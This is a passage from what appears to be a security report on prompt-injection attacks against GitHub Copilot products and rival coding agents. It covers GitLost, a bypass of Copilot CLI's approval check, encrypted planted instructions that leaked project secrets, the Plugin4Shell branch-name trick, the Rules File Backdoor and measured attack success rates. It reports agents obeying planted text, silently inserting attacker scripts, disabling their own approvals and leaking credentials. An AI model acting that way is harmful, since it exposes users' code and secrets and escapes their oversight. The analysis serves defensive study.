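If the gateway applies the rules as described, a workflow like Noma's can no longer publish a private file unless its owner opts out. Agentic Workflows run in strict mode by default, which rejects a complete opt-out, but an owner can still exempt particular MCP servers from the rule about public destinations. Early reports that GitLost had no code fix are therefore probably out of date, although no one appears to have publicly repeated Noma's test under the new rules.

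These rules resemble the information flow control GitHub was testing after Stepankin's audit of agent mode. Adding a persuasive word to an issue should not affect them.

### Evidence of real attacks

Noma leaked only its own test data. In September 2026, Cross found no reports of real attacks using GitLost and no CVE number for it (*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*).

Attackers have tried related methods, however. Microsoft found prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. In one case, someone filed an issue disguised as a feature request in a copy of a large documentation project. The project's AI bot added hidden malicious code to a page and opened a pull request. The code could have stolen visitors' login sessions if the project had accepted and published the change. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the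 copy to find out which instructions worked.

These attempts show that people outside security companies are trying to use issues to control automated agents. Microsoft does not connect the attempts with GitLost or identify Copilot as the agent involved.

### Product flaw or configuration risk

mcp.directory quotes several developers who objected to the disclosure in comments on Noma's test issue. They pointed out that the researchers had created a token with access to private code and given it to an agent that answered public questions. GitHub already advised owners in its documentation to grant access only to the repositories they needed. A commenter on Hacker News compared the test to running strangers' code in an automated job that holds company secrets, a mistake that predates AI agents.

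The objection is right about where the access came from, so Noma exaggerated when it implied that any organisation using Agentic Workflows was open to the attack. If an organisation had kept the default access, the agent could not reach its other private repositories.

But a researcher has to set up a risky configuration to test it, as mcp.directory argues in reply. The important question is how many companies have a similar set-up, and nobody has published a count for Agentic Workflows. For other products, Cross cites the security company Aikido, which found that at least five Fortune 500 companies had a related weakness in automated jobs that used agents such as Gemini CLI or Claude Code. One token for a whole organisation is also easier to manage than one for each repository, so the mistake is easy to make.

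*GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* reports Levi's argument that the product is flawed because the agent had access to private repositories, took input from a public one, and had a built-in way to publish the result. Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". *GitInject* (2026), a study of AI agents in automated GitHub jobs, treats this combination as the precondition for prompt injection attacks.

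GitHub had reason to expect the problem. In May 2025, Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* described a very similar attack, in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a public issue to make an agent reveal private information through GitHub's MCP server. Agentic Workflows use the same server.

Each part of Noma's configuration has a legitimate use. A company might want an agent to check whether a bug in its public library comes from private code, and to answer the person who reported it. The danger comes from combining the parts, and GitHub's software could have detected that combination. Instead, according to mcp.directory, the workflow limited which repositories the agent could read and which actions it could propose, but accepted any text in the comment.

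GitLost is best understood as a risky configuration that the product should have blocked. The owner's token made the leak possible, but GitHub had promised protection against an agent that misused its permitted tools, and posting comments is the most obvious tool to misuse. The July rules weaken Noma's view, reported by The Next Web, that code cannot fix the flaw, because code can keep the model's answer from carrying private data into a public repository even if it may not stop the model from following a stranger's request.

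Some companies will still want an exemption so that their agents can use private code to answer public questions. Cleaning up the issue text, one of the measures Noma recommends, would not have removed this request, because it was written in ordinary, visible English. A maintainer could instead approve each comment before the workflow posts it, though this would use up some of the time the agent saves. A Hacker News commenter proposed giving the agent no more access than the person who opened the issue. This is close to the rule suggested for Chat after CamoLeak and has the same drawback.

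## Copilot CLI reports that GitHub did not treat as vulnerabilities

Two reports on Copilot CLI, the version of Copilot that runs in a terminal, led to an argument similar to the one over GitLost, which was about who is responsible when an owner gives an agent risky access. In February 2026, the security company PromptArmor made Copilot CLI download and run malware without asking the user. In October, Adversa AI, another security company, made it send a project's secrets to an outside server. Both were demonstrations by researchers, and GitHub declined to treat either as a vulnerability. A different flaw, published in September, affected plugins for Copilot and three rival agents.

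### How Copilot CLI decides whether to ask

Once the user has trusted the folder, for one session or permanently, Copilot CLI decides separately whether to allow each tool call. GitHub gives `touch`, `chmod`, `node` and `sed` as examples of commands that can trigger a confirmation prompt in manual mode. The decision can also depend on a command's arguments and on what the user approved earlier. In assisted mode, a second language model approves the requests it judges safe.

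PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* lists three cases in which a command runs without an approval prompt: the user has approved that command in advance, the user has turned off all approvals, or the command is on a built-in list of read-only commands.

Copilot CLI also checks which files and web addresses a command will use. By default, it allows access to the current folder, its subfolders and the system's temporary folder, and it asks before contacting any address. To find the files, it splits the command into pieces and picks out those that look like paths. It looks for addresses only in certain commands that access the network, such as `curl` and `wget`. GitHub warns that both searches can miss things. For example, a command may read an address from a file or assemble it from several pieces.

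These checks examine a command's text before it runs. The shell, the program that runs terminal commands, then interprets the same text by its own, more complicated rules. If the two interpretations differ, Copilot CLI may approve one action and the shell may perform another. A sandbox avoids this problem because it limits what a command can do while running, however the command is written. GitHub offers local and cloud sandboxes, but Adversa AI's *GitHub Copilot Agent Security Risks* notes that sandboxing is off by default.

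If a user permanently approves a command, the approval applies only in that repository or folder, but according to GitHub, permanent approval of a web domain applies to every later session. A developer who permanently approves a large hosting site while working on their own project has therefore also approved it for any stranger's project they open later.

### What Autopilot changes

Copilot CLI normally waits for the user's next message after each response. In Autopilot mode, it continues the task on its own. GitHub lists the `--autopilot` option separately from the options that skip approvals, such as `--allow-all-tools`, so a user can turn on Autopilot and still restrict what the agent may do.

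An agent can't work unattended if it keeps stopping at approval dialogs. The `--yolo` option turns off approvals for tools, files and URLs all at once, much like VS Code's auto-approve setting. GitHub strongly recommends using it only in an isolated environment and warns users never to set up a shortcut that applies it every time they start the program. Tools the user has explicitly denied stay blocked even with `--yolo`.

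### A read-only command that started other programs

PromptArmor published its finding two days after Copilot CLI became generally available. In the demonstration, a user clones an open-source project and asks Copilot for help with the code. Copilot reads the README, which contains planted instructions, and runs a command that downloads and starts malware. The user sees no confirmation prompt and does nothing after asking the question.

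To check that the protection worked, PromptArmor first asked Copilot to contact a harmless site with `curl`, and Copilot requested approval. The attack got a similar download past the same check by putting another command in front.

That command was on the read-only list. People mostly use it to display information, which is harmless, but it can also start any program named in its arguments. Copilot CLI found the command on the list and approved the whole line, treating the names of a download tool and a shell as plain arguments. The shell that executed the line started both programs.

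The same mistake also disabled the check on web addresses, which had appeared to be an independent protection. Copilot CLI looks for addresses only in commands that it recognises as using the network, and it had not recognised the download tool.

PromptArmor notes that the instructions could come from a web search result, an MCP server response or the output of a terminal command, as well as from the README. Its demonstration shows that the approval check could fail, but PromptArmor does not report how often the model followed the planted instructions.

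This trick worked only on macOS. PromptArmor said it had found others, some specific to Windows and some that worked on any system, including ways to read and write files that the user had not approved. It withheld details of the other tricks because GitHub had not fixed them.

### GitHub's reply to PromptArmor

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 25 February 2026, and GitHub closed the report the next day. GitHub confirmed the finding but called it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". It added that it might make the feature stricter in future and that the report did not qualify for a reward.

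GitHub gave almost the same answer to Aonan Guan's report on the Copilot coding agent before it reopened that case. But it told Guan that it could not reproduce the attack, whereas it accepted that PromptArmor's attack worked and disagreed only about how serious it was. It did not explain why it considered the risk small.

GitHub does not appear to have announced a fix since. In August 2026, its documentation still described read-only shell commands as running automatically. By November, the documentation also said that whether Copilot CLI asks for approval can depend on a command's arguments. A check of that kind could have caught PromptArmor's command, but the documentation doesn't mention that command or say when the behaviour began. GitHub may have fixed the problem without announcing it, and users would have to test their own version to find out.

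### Instructions that the agent decrypted itself

Adversa AI's demonstration used Cryptographic Context Injection, a technique the company had already shown on two chatbots, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. The attacker encrypts the planted instructions and puts the key on the same page. In the company's August 2026 account, the encryption was AES, a widely used standard.

Encryption hides the attacker's instructions from filters that search web pages for suspicious text. A simpler encoding could hide them too, but a language model can often decode one by itself. To decrypt AES, it has to write and run a short program.

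According to Adversa, this extra step makes the model more likely to follow the instructions, because they arrive as the output of a program it has just run rather than as part of a stranger's web page. The output has no label showing their source, and the model treats them as its own work. In Grok, a request to summarise a page was enough to leak the user's chat data.

Copilot CLI was a more serious target because it runs on a developer's computer with the developer's access. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes the October test. The user had Autopilot on and asked Copilot to read one web page. Copilot decrypted the hidden text, followed its instructions and sent Adversa's server the contents of `.env.prod`, a file where many projects keep the passwords and keys for their live service. The contents arrived 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen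 showed that they had left the computer.

One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. If the user leaves the model selection on Auto, Copilot chooses the model. Adversa objected that such a user "does not choose, and does not see" which model handles the session.

It is less clear which approvals the user had waived. Heaton describes Autopilot as a mode that never stops to ask, but GitHub has separate settings for continuing without the user and for skipping approvals. Under the ordinary rules, Copilot CLI would have asked before opening the page and before contacting Adversa's server, and probably before running the decryption program too. The user apparently saw none of these requests, so the session most likely had automatic approval on as well. If it did not, Adversa had also found a way past the approval checks, which would be much more serious.

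Heaton reports that GitHub told The Register it rejected the finding because the user had chosen to direct the agent to untrusted content. There is no sign that GitHub changed Copilot CLI in response. In November, as in August, its documentation advised people who turn off approvals to consider a sandbox.

A sandbox would have helped only if it blocked the connection to Adversa's server, because the agent needs to read the project's files and `.env.prod` is usually one of them. Keeping live passwords off developers' computers, as Heaton recommends, would have left the attacker with nothing valuable to take from that file.

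After Michael Stepankin's audit of VS Code, GitHub was testing information flow control, which would be a more general defence. It would treat anything a program produced from an untrusted page as untrusted, however many steps the agent had performed on it, so it would not have to recognise the encrypted instructions.

### The plugin flaw in four coding agents

In September 2026, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported a weakness shared by the main coding agents. This was almost certainly Plugin4Shell, which the security company AIR published on 17 September. Both reports cover the same four products, and The Information lists AIR among its report's keywords.

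Plugin4Shell concerns plugins, which developers install from online marketplaces to add features to an agent. It is not a prompt injection, because no model has to follow planted text. Plugins run with the same access to the developer's computer as the agent. AIR had earlier described the takeover of the repositories behind 925 such add-ons, which affected 134,000 agents. To guard against such takeovers, a marketplace can review one version of a plugin and record its commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies that version. The agent should then install only the version with that code.

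AIR's *Plugin4Shell* found that the agents requested the right version but never checked that they had received it. Constantin (2026), in a news article also titled *Plugin4Shell*, explains how an attacker could exploit this. Git, the system that stores the plugin's code, allows a branch name to look exactly like a commit hash. If a name matches both a branch and a commit, Git chooses the branch. Someone who controls the plugin's repository can therefore name a branch after the approved version's commit hash, fill it with malicious code and make it the default. The agent then installs the malicious code and reports that it has installed the approved version.

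Gemini CLI had a slightly different form of the same mistake. In each agent, the fix is about one line of code that compares the installed version with the approved one and stops if they differ.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click", meaning the victim does not have to do anything. *Plugin4Shell* (sakis, 2026) adds that automatic plugin updates must be on. The attacker must also control the repository of a plugin that the victim uses.

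AIR notes that GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the attack against Copilot users also requires a plugin whose code is hosted on another site. A marketplace that accepted only plugins hosted on GitHub would largely protect Copilot, but it would exclude hosts that the agents officially support. AIR has a commercial interest because it sells its own plugin marketplace, which it says was not affected.

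Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by 21 September, but this delay does not show that it rejected the report, whereas GitHub did reject the reports from PromptArmor and Adversa.

### Whether the user accepted the risk

GitHub's best argument is that the user in each demonstration made a choice before anything went wrong. PromptArmor's user trusted a folder they had just downloaded from a stranger. Adversa's user let the agent work unattended and told it which page to read. Running a stranger's code is dangerous, and no development tool can protect someone who insists on doing it. Microsoft made a similar argument to Tenable about hostile file names in VS Code.

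GitHub did not mention folder trust in its reply to PromptArmor, and folder trust would have been a poor defence of its decision. Copilot CLI's warning in a new folder begins "With your permission, Copilot may execute code or bash commands". Someone who reads this will expect Copilot to ask again before it runs anything dangerous. According to the documentation, all web addresses also needed approval by default. The user had not waived either protection and had only asked for help with the code.

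Trusting the folder also doesn't cover everything the agent reads. The planted text could come from a web search, even if the folder contains only the developer's own work.

These products already rely heavily on the trust dialog. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how a cloned project could run code outside any sandbox after a single keypress in the dialog, and names Copilot along with Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. On the servers companies use for automated jobs, the attack required no keypress. If agreeing to open a project counts as accepting whatever happens next, the later approval prompts have little purpose.

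GitHub could have defended its decision better by pointing out that a program that checks commands by reading their text will always miss some. VS Code's developers do not treat their own automatic approvals as a security boundary for this reason. If GitHub sees the read-only list the same way, each new bypass is another example of a known limit, which would fit its description of PromptArmor's finding as a "known issue". But GitHub also tells users that destructive commands and web access require their explicit approval, and users reasonably rely on that.

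Microsoft treated the same outcome as a vulnerability in VS Code, issuing CVE-2026-70335 in August 2026 for a flaw that let planted text make the agent run commands without a confirmation prompt. PromptArmor's attack had the same effect on a developer's own computer six months earlier, but GitHub did not consider it significant. The published descriptions don't explain the different treatment. PromptArmor's finding should also have counted as a vulnerability, because an approval check that was switched on failed.

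Adversa's case is harder to decide. If the user had turned off approvals, Copilot CLI did what its documentation warns it can do, and no protection failed. But the user could not have recognised the page as malicious by reading it, because the instructions were hidden and encrypted. The user also did not choose the model, since model selection was set to Auto, and whether the attack could work depended on the model. GitHub controls Auto, so it could keep the weakest model out of unattended sessions without conceding that the behaviour is a vulnerability.

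The classification matters because Copilot CLI runs on the user's computer, where old copies stay in use until people update them. With a CVE, companies could have searched for the affected version and installed a fixed one. PromptArmor's report led to neither version being identified, so companies have to limit the tool themselves.

PromptArmor warns that the option to block individual commands does not cover every command that can slip past the check. The `--available-tools` option is stricter, because it removes every tool that the user has not listed. Without a terminal tool, Copilot could not have run PromptArmor's command however an attacker wrote it, but it also could not have run the project's tests.

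## Measured success rates of injection against Copilot

Most researchers who attacked Copilot published a successful run without counting their failures. Adversa AI was an exception, reporting that its attack worked in half of the attempts against one model in Copilot CLI. A September 2025 study ran many injection attacks on Copilot in VS Code under fixed conditions, with approvals turned off, and counted all the results. The attacks succeeded 52.2% of the time with one model and 41.1% with another.

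### Why a single demonstration gives no rate

Researchers often adjust the planted text until the attack works and then record that run, so the video can look the same whether the attack works nine times in ten or once in fifty.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. *GitInject* ran each of its attacks five times and calculates that five failures in a row are still consistent with an attack that works 43.4% of the time, and five successes with one that works only 56.6% of the time. By the same method (a 95% Wilson interval), one success in one attempt is consistent with any rate above about 21%, and only if the researcher had decided beforehand to count that run.

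### Rule files and the Rules File Backdoor

The September 2025 study planted text in rule files, which tell a coding agent how to write code for a project, such as which libraries to use. Cursor keeps them in the `.cursor/rules` folder, and Copilot's equivalent is `copilot-instructions.md`. Developers share these files online. An attacker who gets text into one has an advantage, because the agent is set up to take instructions from rule files.

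In March 2025, Pillar Security demonstrated an attack it called the Rules File Backdoor. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a rule file that appeared to give harmless advice but also contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters. When a developer asked for a simple web page, the agent added a script from the attacker's site. SC Media reported that both Copilot and Cursor added the script without mentioning it in their replies. The agent didn't need to run a command, since the script would run when someone opened the page.

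Pillar gave no success rate for the attack, which it reported to GitHub on 12 March. GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, GitHub (2025) added a warning on github.com for files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps people who view the file there, but it doesn't stop the text from reaching the model.

### The AIShellJack tests

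*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures attacks through rule files using a testing program called AIShellJack. The researchers made 314 payloads, or pieces of planted text, from a public library of commands for testing security software. The payloads cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of real attackers' methods. The researchers removed words such as "steal" from the descriptions and presented each command as a required debugging step.

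For each test, AIShellJack opened the editor, loaded a project with a poisoned rule file and asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules. It then logged the agent's terminal commands for up to three minutes. The researchers ran each test once. These are the success rates on a TypeScript project of about 8,000 lines:

| Model | Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Cursor 1.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
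| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 73.9% |
| Chosen automatically by the editor | Not available | 83.4% |

The paper also gives 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini, but 73.9% is more likely to be right because it and the paper's figures for failed attacks add up to about 100%.

The success rate of up to 84% comes from Cursor alone, though later summaries, including the one in *GitInject*, often give it for Copilot and Cursor together. The researchers tested Cursor on five codebases but Copilot only on the TypeScript one, so they did not measure how much Copilot's rate varies between projects.

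### What counted as a success

AIShellJack counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the attacker's command, even partly. The program looked for a match with at least a fifth of the expected command, or for any overlap beyond routine steps such as changing folders. Because this test is loose, two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. The program had classified 99.1% of them correctly, and 89.6% of the successful attacks in this sample had run in full. If the same share applied to Copilot, about 47% of attacks with Claude and 37% with Gemini would have run in full, but this estimate is rough because the sample included both editors.

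The researchers turned on automatic approval in VS Code and left the list of forbidden commands empty, so the rates measure how often the model issued the attacker's command when no confirmation was required. If confirmation had been required, the results would also have depended on whether the developer noticed the command and refused it.

However, approvals were not a dependable barrier in version 1.102, because planted text could make the agent turn them off, as in Rehberger's attack. The model would have had to follow an extra instruction to do this, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how often it would. Version 1.104 added a confirmation for edits to settings files and a warning about auto-approval. These mainly help developers who want to keep their approvals on, so they might have made little difference in this test.

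The researchers also checked whether blocking the agent's terminal would be enough. They changed the payloads so that the agent would write the attacker's command into the project's source code. In 277 of 314 tests on a Python project (88.2%), the code contained the malicious pattern, and a developer who later ran the program would have run the command too. These tests probably used Cursor, the only editor the researchers otherwise used on that project.

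### How much the wording mattered

In a smaller experiment on Cursor with 20 payloads, changing the developer's request had little effect, and between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded for each request. Changing how the planted text presented the command had a much larger effect. The best version succeeded 19 times, and a version that no longer called the step compulsory never succeeded.

Copilot's rates are specific to one style of planted text, plain-language instructions that the researchers did not try to disguise. An attacker who kept adjusting the text might do better. A vendor could also train its product to reject this style, which would lower the measured rate without giving much protection against others.

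The success rates also differed by kind of attack. Copilot with Gemini had the lower overall rate, but it followed 11 of the 14 payloads that searched for poorly protected credentials, compared with 8 for Claude. Claude followed 26 of the 38 payloads for gaining more control over the computer, compared with 16 for Gemini. With numbers this small, neither model is clearly safer for every purpose.

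In most failed attacks on Copilot with Gemini, the agent ran only ordinary development commands. The researchers did not record the models' reasoning, so Gemini may have detected the danger or missed the instruction. Gemini's lower attack success rate also differs from GitHub's informal impression that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model, though that impression was based on text planted in issues.

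### The authors' article of May 2026

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the range of 41% to 84% without reporting new tests. It also surveys other places where attackers can plant text, such as file names, MCP servers and skills (folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task). It cites a study by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 publicly shared skills.

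The article also blames the lack of separation between trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. It advises developers to check shared files before importing them and to limit what the agent can access.

Two details in the article need correcting. It suggests that the researchers tested Copilot on all five codebases, but the original 2,826 results are nine sets of 314, only two of which were for Copilot. It also misidentifies the flaw in which Copilot turned on its own auto-approve setting as CVE-2025-62222 instead of CVE-2025-53773.

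### GitInject and agents in automated workflows

Unlike AIShellJack, which tested agents in an editor, *GitInject* tested agents that review pull requests and answer issues automatically on GitHub Actions. It covered workflows built on Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, but not Copilot. It created temporary repositories, ran the real workflows and checked what happened, for example whether a token had leaked or a reviewer had missed a planted security flaw.

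The tests put the planted text either in the description of a pull request or issue, or in a configuration file such as `CLAUDE.md`. An outsider added the configuration file in a pull request, and the agent loaded it as if the project's owner had written it. Six of the nine models resisted every instruction in a description, but seven followed both attacks that used a configuration file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted in both places.

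AIShellJack's rule files resemble these configuration files, so its rates for Copilot may be higher than an attacker would achieve with an issue or a pull request description. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different products and attacks.

### Tests from 2026

Several newer studies include more recent models, but only one of those described here, *MOSAIC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested a Copilot product. It tested Copilot CLI on attacks in which the agent runs commands that are harmless individually but harmful together. Its test of explicit planted instructions, in the style of AIShellJack, used Claude Code with five models.

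*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on poisoned repositories, and *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on malicious skills. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) included 30 ordinary injections through emails, files and web pages.

| Study | Agent | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Code | Explicit planted instructions | 2.2% |
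| Wu and colleagues | Copilot CLI | Combinations of ordinary commands | 96.2% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Poisoned test file | 51.3% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | Poisoned test file | 11.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini CLI | Malicious skills | 95.5–96.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code | Malicious skills | 71.6–74.0% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex | Ordinary injections | 23.3% |
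| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code | Ordinary injections | 16.7% |

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, collected attacks that people had posted on GitHub. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 attacks hidden in HTML comments. Some probably came from security researchers, but Nakibly and Babo counted those that could have done real harm. One of the 43 was in the repository for GitHub's own Copilot SDK.

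The researchers gave each attack to five models acting as the kind of agent it targeted, with imitation tools that recorded the model's requests without carrying them out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, followed 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), and the other four models followed none. No attack worked once the researchers removed the HTML comments. They did not test Copilot itself, and they collected only one response per attack, so they could not see whether a model would have followed the attack later in a longer task.

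Four models had no failures in 43 attacks, which is encouraging, but 11 of those attacks were copies of the same issue by one account. Even if all 43 had been independent, a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

### Which comparisons the data allow

The best comparison for Copilot is with Cursor in the AIShellJack tests, which used the same payloads, project and two models for both editors. Attacks succeeded less often against Copilot with each model, which suggests that it was more resistant than Cursor to this style of attack in mid-2025, at least on that project with approvals off.

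The rates of 41–52% for Copilot in 2025 and 2.2% for Claude Code in 2026 do not show that Copilot improved, because the product, the models and the payloads all differed. *Beyond the Payload* found that GPT-5.4 was over four times as likely to fail on the same task in Codex as in OpenCode, so the product alone can make a large difference. Copilot's current rate with a new model would need to be tested separately.

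The attack that succeeded 96.2% of the time against Copilot CLI was designed to avoid obviously malicious instructions, so this rate does not show that Copilot CLI follows almost every planted instruction.

### Why a low rate still matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 2.2% success rate, an attacker has about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and about 89% in 100. At 41.1%, the chance is about 80% in three attempts.

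Real attempts are not fully independent. In *GitInject*, all five runs of each attack on GitHub gave the same result, so an attacker would gain little by repeating a failed payload unchanged. But attackers can reword the payload and test each version on their own copy first, so the average success rate across payloads matters less than the rate of the best one.

Attackers can also reach many people with one text. If 1,000 developers used a poisoned rule file and the attack worked on 2.2% of them, there would be about 22 victims. Reducing the rate from 41.1% to 2.2% would spare almost 390 others, but one stolen credential can be enough to compromise a whole project.

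Attackers also seem to face few consequences for failed attempts on GitHub. When Nakibly and Babo rechecked the 43 attacks in November 2026, 34 were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had already closed. Only one of the targeted projects had deleted the attack.

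## How the fixes compare and what they add to the Copilot security record

No model resists every planted instruction, so Copilot's users depend on the controls around the model and on how quickly GitHub and Microsoft fix them. The table lists the main cases in rough order of disclosure or repair and, where both dates are public, gives the number of days from the researcher's report to the fix.

| Case | Entry point | User action | Result | Days to fix | CVE and score | Control changed |
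|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image leak in VS Code | Source file | Asks about the code | Chat contents leaked | 108 at most | None known | Images restricted |
| Rules File Backdoor | Shared rule file | Adopts the file, asks for code | Attacker's script in a web page | 50, warning only | None known | Warning about hidden text |
| Trusted-domain leak | Issue | Asks about the issue | Token leaked | Not public | Probably CVE-2025-21264, 7.1 | Approval for web addresses |
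| Simple Browser leak | Issue | Asks about the issue | Token leaked | Not public | None known | Approval for new addresses |
| Changed MCP command | Issue | Asks about the issue | Code execution | Not public | None known | Edits outside the workspace |
| Auto-approve attack | Project file | Asks about the project | Code execution | 44 in Visual Studio, probably 74 in VS Code | CVE-2025-53773, 7.8 | Approval for sensitive files |
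| Late edit to an issue | Issue | Assigns it to the coding agent | Repository secrets exposed | 2 for the trigger, 41–71 for late edits | None known | Workflow trigger and late edits |
| CamoLeak | Pull request | Asks Chat about it | Private code and keys leaked | About 60 | None, 9.6 | Images removed from Chat |
| Hostile file name | Project file name | Sends a message, approves actions | Local file leaked | No fix announced | None known | None announced |
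| Workspace file | Project file | Asks for help | Code execution | Not public | CVE-2025-64660, 8.0 | Not described |
| Lock-file backdoor | Issue | Assigns it, merges the result | Backdoor in an application | Not public | None known | None announced |
| RoguePilot | Issue and pull request | Opens a Codespace from the issue | Repository token leaked | Not public | None known | Not described |
| Read-only command in Copilot CLI | README | Asks about the project | Malware run | No fix announced | None known | None announced |
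| Comment and Control | Issue | Assigns it to the coding agent | Credentials published | No fix announced | None known | None announced |
| Patch-tool bypass | Issue | Clicks "Code with agent mode" | Code execution, token leaked | Not public | Probably CVE-2026-41109, 8.8 | Probably the path check |
| GitLost | Public issue | None in some set-ups | Private file published | Not public | None known | Limits on private data |
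| Encrypted web page | Web page | Asks Copilot CLI to read it | Project secrets leaked | Report rejected | None known | None announced |

### How long the repairs took

Only four cases have enough dates to calculate how long an actual fix took. The 108 days for the 2024 image leak is a maximum, because GitHub confirmed that fix only after Rehberger asked about it. CamoLeak's 60 days start when Mayraz found the flaw, so the time from his report may have been shorter.

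All of these fixes except the one for the image leak came within the 90 days that many researchers allow before publishing. But an average repair time would understate how long GitHub takes, because it would leave out unfixed cases. GitHub closed PromptArmor's report within a day, and more than nine months later it has not announced a fix.

The fastest repair took two days because GitHub could fix the flaw by blocking a single workflow trigger. Preventing late edits to issues took until July. Removing images from Chat took about two months, longer than Microsoft needed to patch Visual Studio, even though GitHub controlled the whole service.

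Hosting matters more once a fix is ready, because it affects how quickly the fix reaches users. When GitHub changed Chat on its servers, every user was protected at once. An editor fix protects only people who install it, and they may need to update both the editor and an extension.

Microsoft now releases new versions of Visual Studio Code (VS Code) much more often than it did in 2025. Version 1.104 came out on 11 September 2025 and version 1.105 four weeks later. Microsoft's *VS Code Blog* lists versions 1.144, 1.145 and 1.146 on 28 October, 4 November and 11 November 2026. A fix that misses one regular release now waits about a week for the next, and Microsoft can still publish an urgent update in between.

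Since mid-2026, VS Code has also waited two hours before automatically installing a newly published extension version, according to GitHub (2026). This leaves some time to catch a malicious release but hardly delays a security fix.

### Narrow repairs and broader rules

The confirmation prompt for sensitive files has been one of the most useful changes, but it needed repeated fixes. Within eight months of its release, researchers bypassed it using new files, disguised paths and probably a moved file. In August 2026, a year after patching the original flaw, Microsoft reported another that let planted text trigger commands without user confirmation.

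Confirmation rules also leave the decision to the developer, who may approve a setup script in a hostile project as readily as in an ordinary one.

GitHub removed images from Chat, and its July 2026 rules restrict what its agentic workflows can publish. Both measures can stop a leak even if the model follows the planted text and the user notices nothing. They also remove more functionality than the other fixes, so GitHub lets owners opt out of the workflow rules.

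### Cases with no public identifier

Four of the 17 cases have a known or probable CVE number, and all four are flaws in VS Code or Visual Studio. The attacks on Chat, the coding agent, Copilot CLI and Agentic Workflows have no known CVE number. CamoLeak, which has the highest score in the table, has no CVE.

The number of Copilot CVEs reflects how Microsoft and GitHub publish flaws more than where the risk is. Microsoft regularly issues CVE numbers for software that customers install, while GitHub often fixes its services without issuing one. A company that relies on the count would therefore conclude that most of the risk is in the editors.

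As with Comment and Control, a public notice about CamoLeak would still have helped customers, because they could have checked old pull requests for hidden comments.

### Default protections in late 2026

The three main agent products now have different default protections:

| Control | VS Code | Copilot CLI | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Manual, but read-only commands can run automatically | Required for edits, destructive commands and web addresses | None during the work; people review the pull request |
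| Sandbox | Off | Off | Temporary machine at GitHub |
| Network limits | Domain filter off | No general block | Firewall on, with a recommended list of allowed sites |
| Trust | Agents disabled in a new folder | Asks about each new folder | Only users with write access can start it |

The values for VS Code's sandbox and domain filter come from Microsoft's August 2026 *AI settings reference*. The auto-approve setting is also off. VS Code's current documentation still lists the sandbox as a preview on macOS and Linux and as experimental on Windows.

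VS Code now says that the Copilot sandbox allows outbound connections by default, so turning it on does not block the network. In August, the settings reference described the "on" value as isolating both files and network access, so anyone who turned it on earlier may want to run `/sandbox policy` to see what it currently blocks.

The sandbox can also remove a confirmation prompt, because VS Code's new runtime can approve a sandboxed command before checking the user's rules, even if one of those rules requires approval. If the network is open, a planted command could send out project files without the user's confirmation. The sandbox would still protect many files elsewhere on the computer, but developers also have to restrict the network to prevent leaks.

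VS Code also skips manual approval for Agents window sessions that run in a worktree, a separate copy of the project's files. These sessions always use "Allow all", which runs every tool call without confirmation. A worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the developer's, but VS Code warns that it does not limit commands or network access.

Since June 2026, developers have been able to browse a new folder in VS Code before trusting it. This helps people who only want to read the code. But agents stay disabled until the developer trusts the folder, so someone who wants Copilot to review a stranger's project must first lift the restrictions. Vervier's attack started with a request for this kind of review.

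When a user trusts a project, that trust also covers the MCP servers in its configuration, and VS Code starts new or changed servers automatically by default. If planted text makes the agent add a server there, the confirmation for edits to sensitive files may be the only one the user sees. That confirmation does not reliably cover changes made by terminal commands, and automatic approval can bypass it.

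Copilot CLI's sandbox entered public preview on 2 June 2026. GitHub (2026) said the first release focused on isolating shell commands. Users turn it on with `/sandbox enable`, and it stays on for later sessions.

According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can write to the current folder, temporary folders and the project's Git data, but they cannot read the whole home directory. Outbound internet access stays on. When the sandbox blocks a command, Copilot can ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox, so this protection may again depend on a confirmation prompt.

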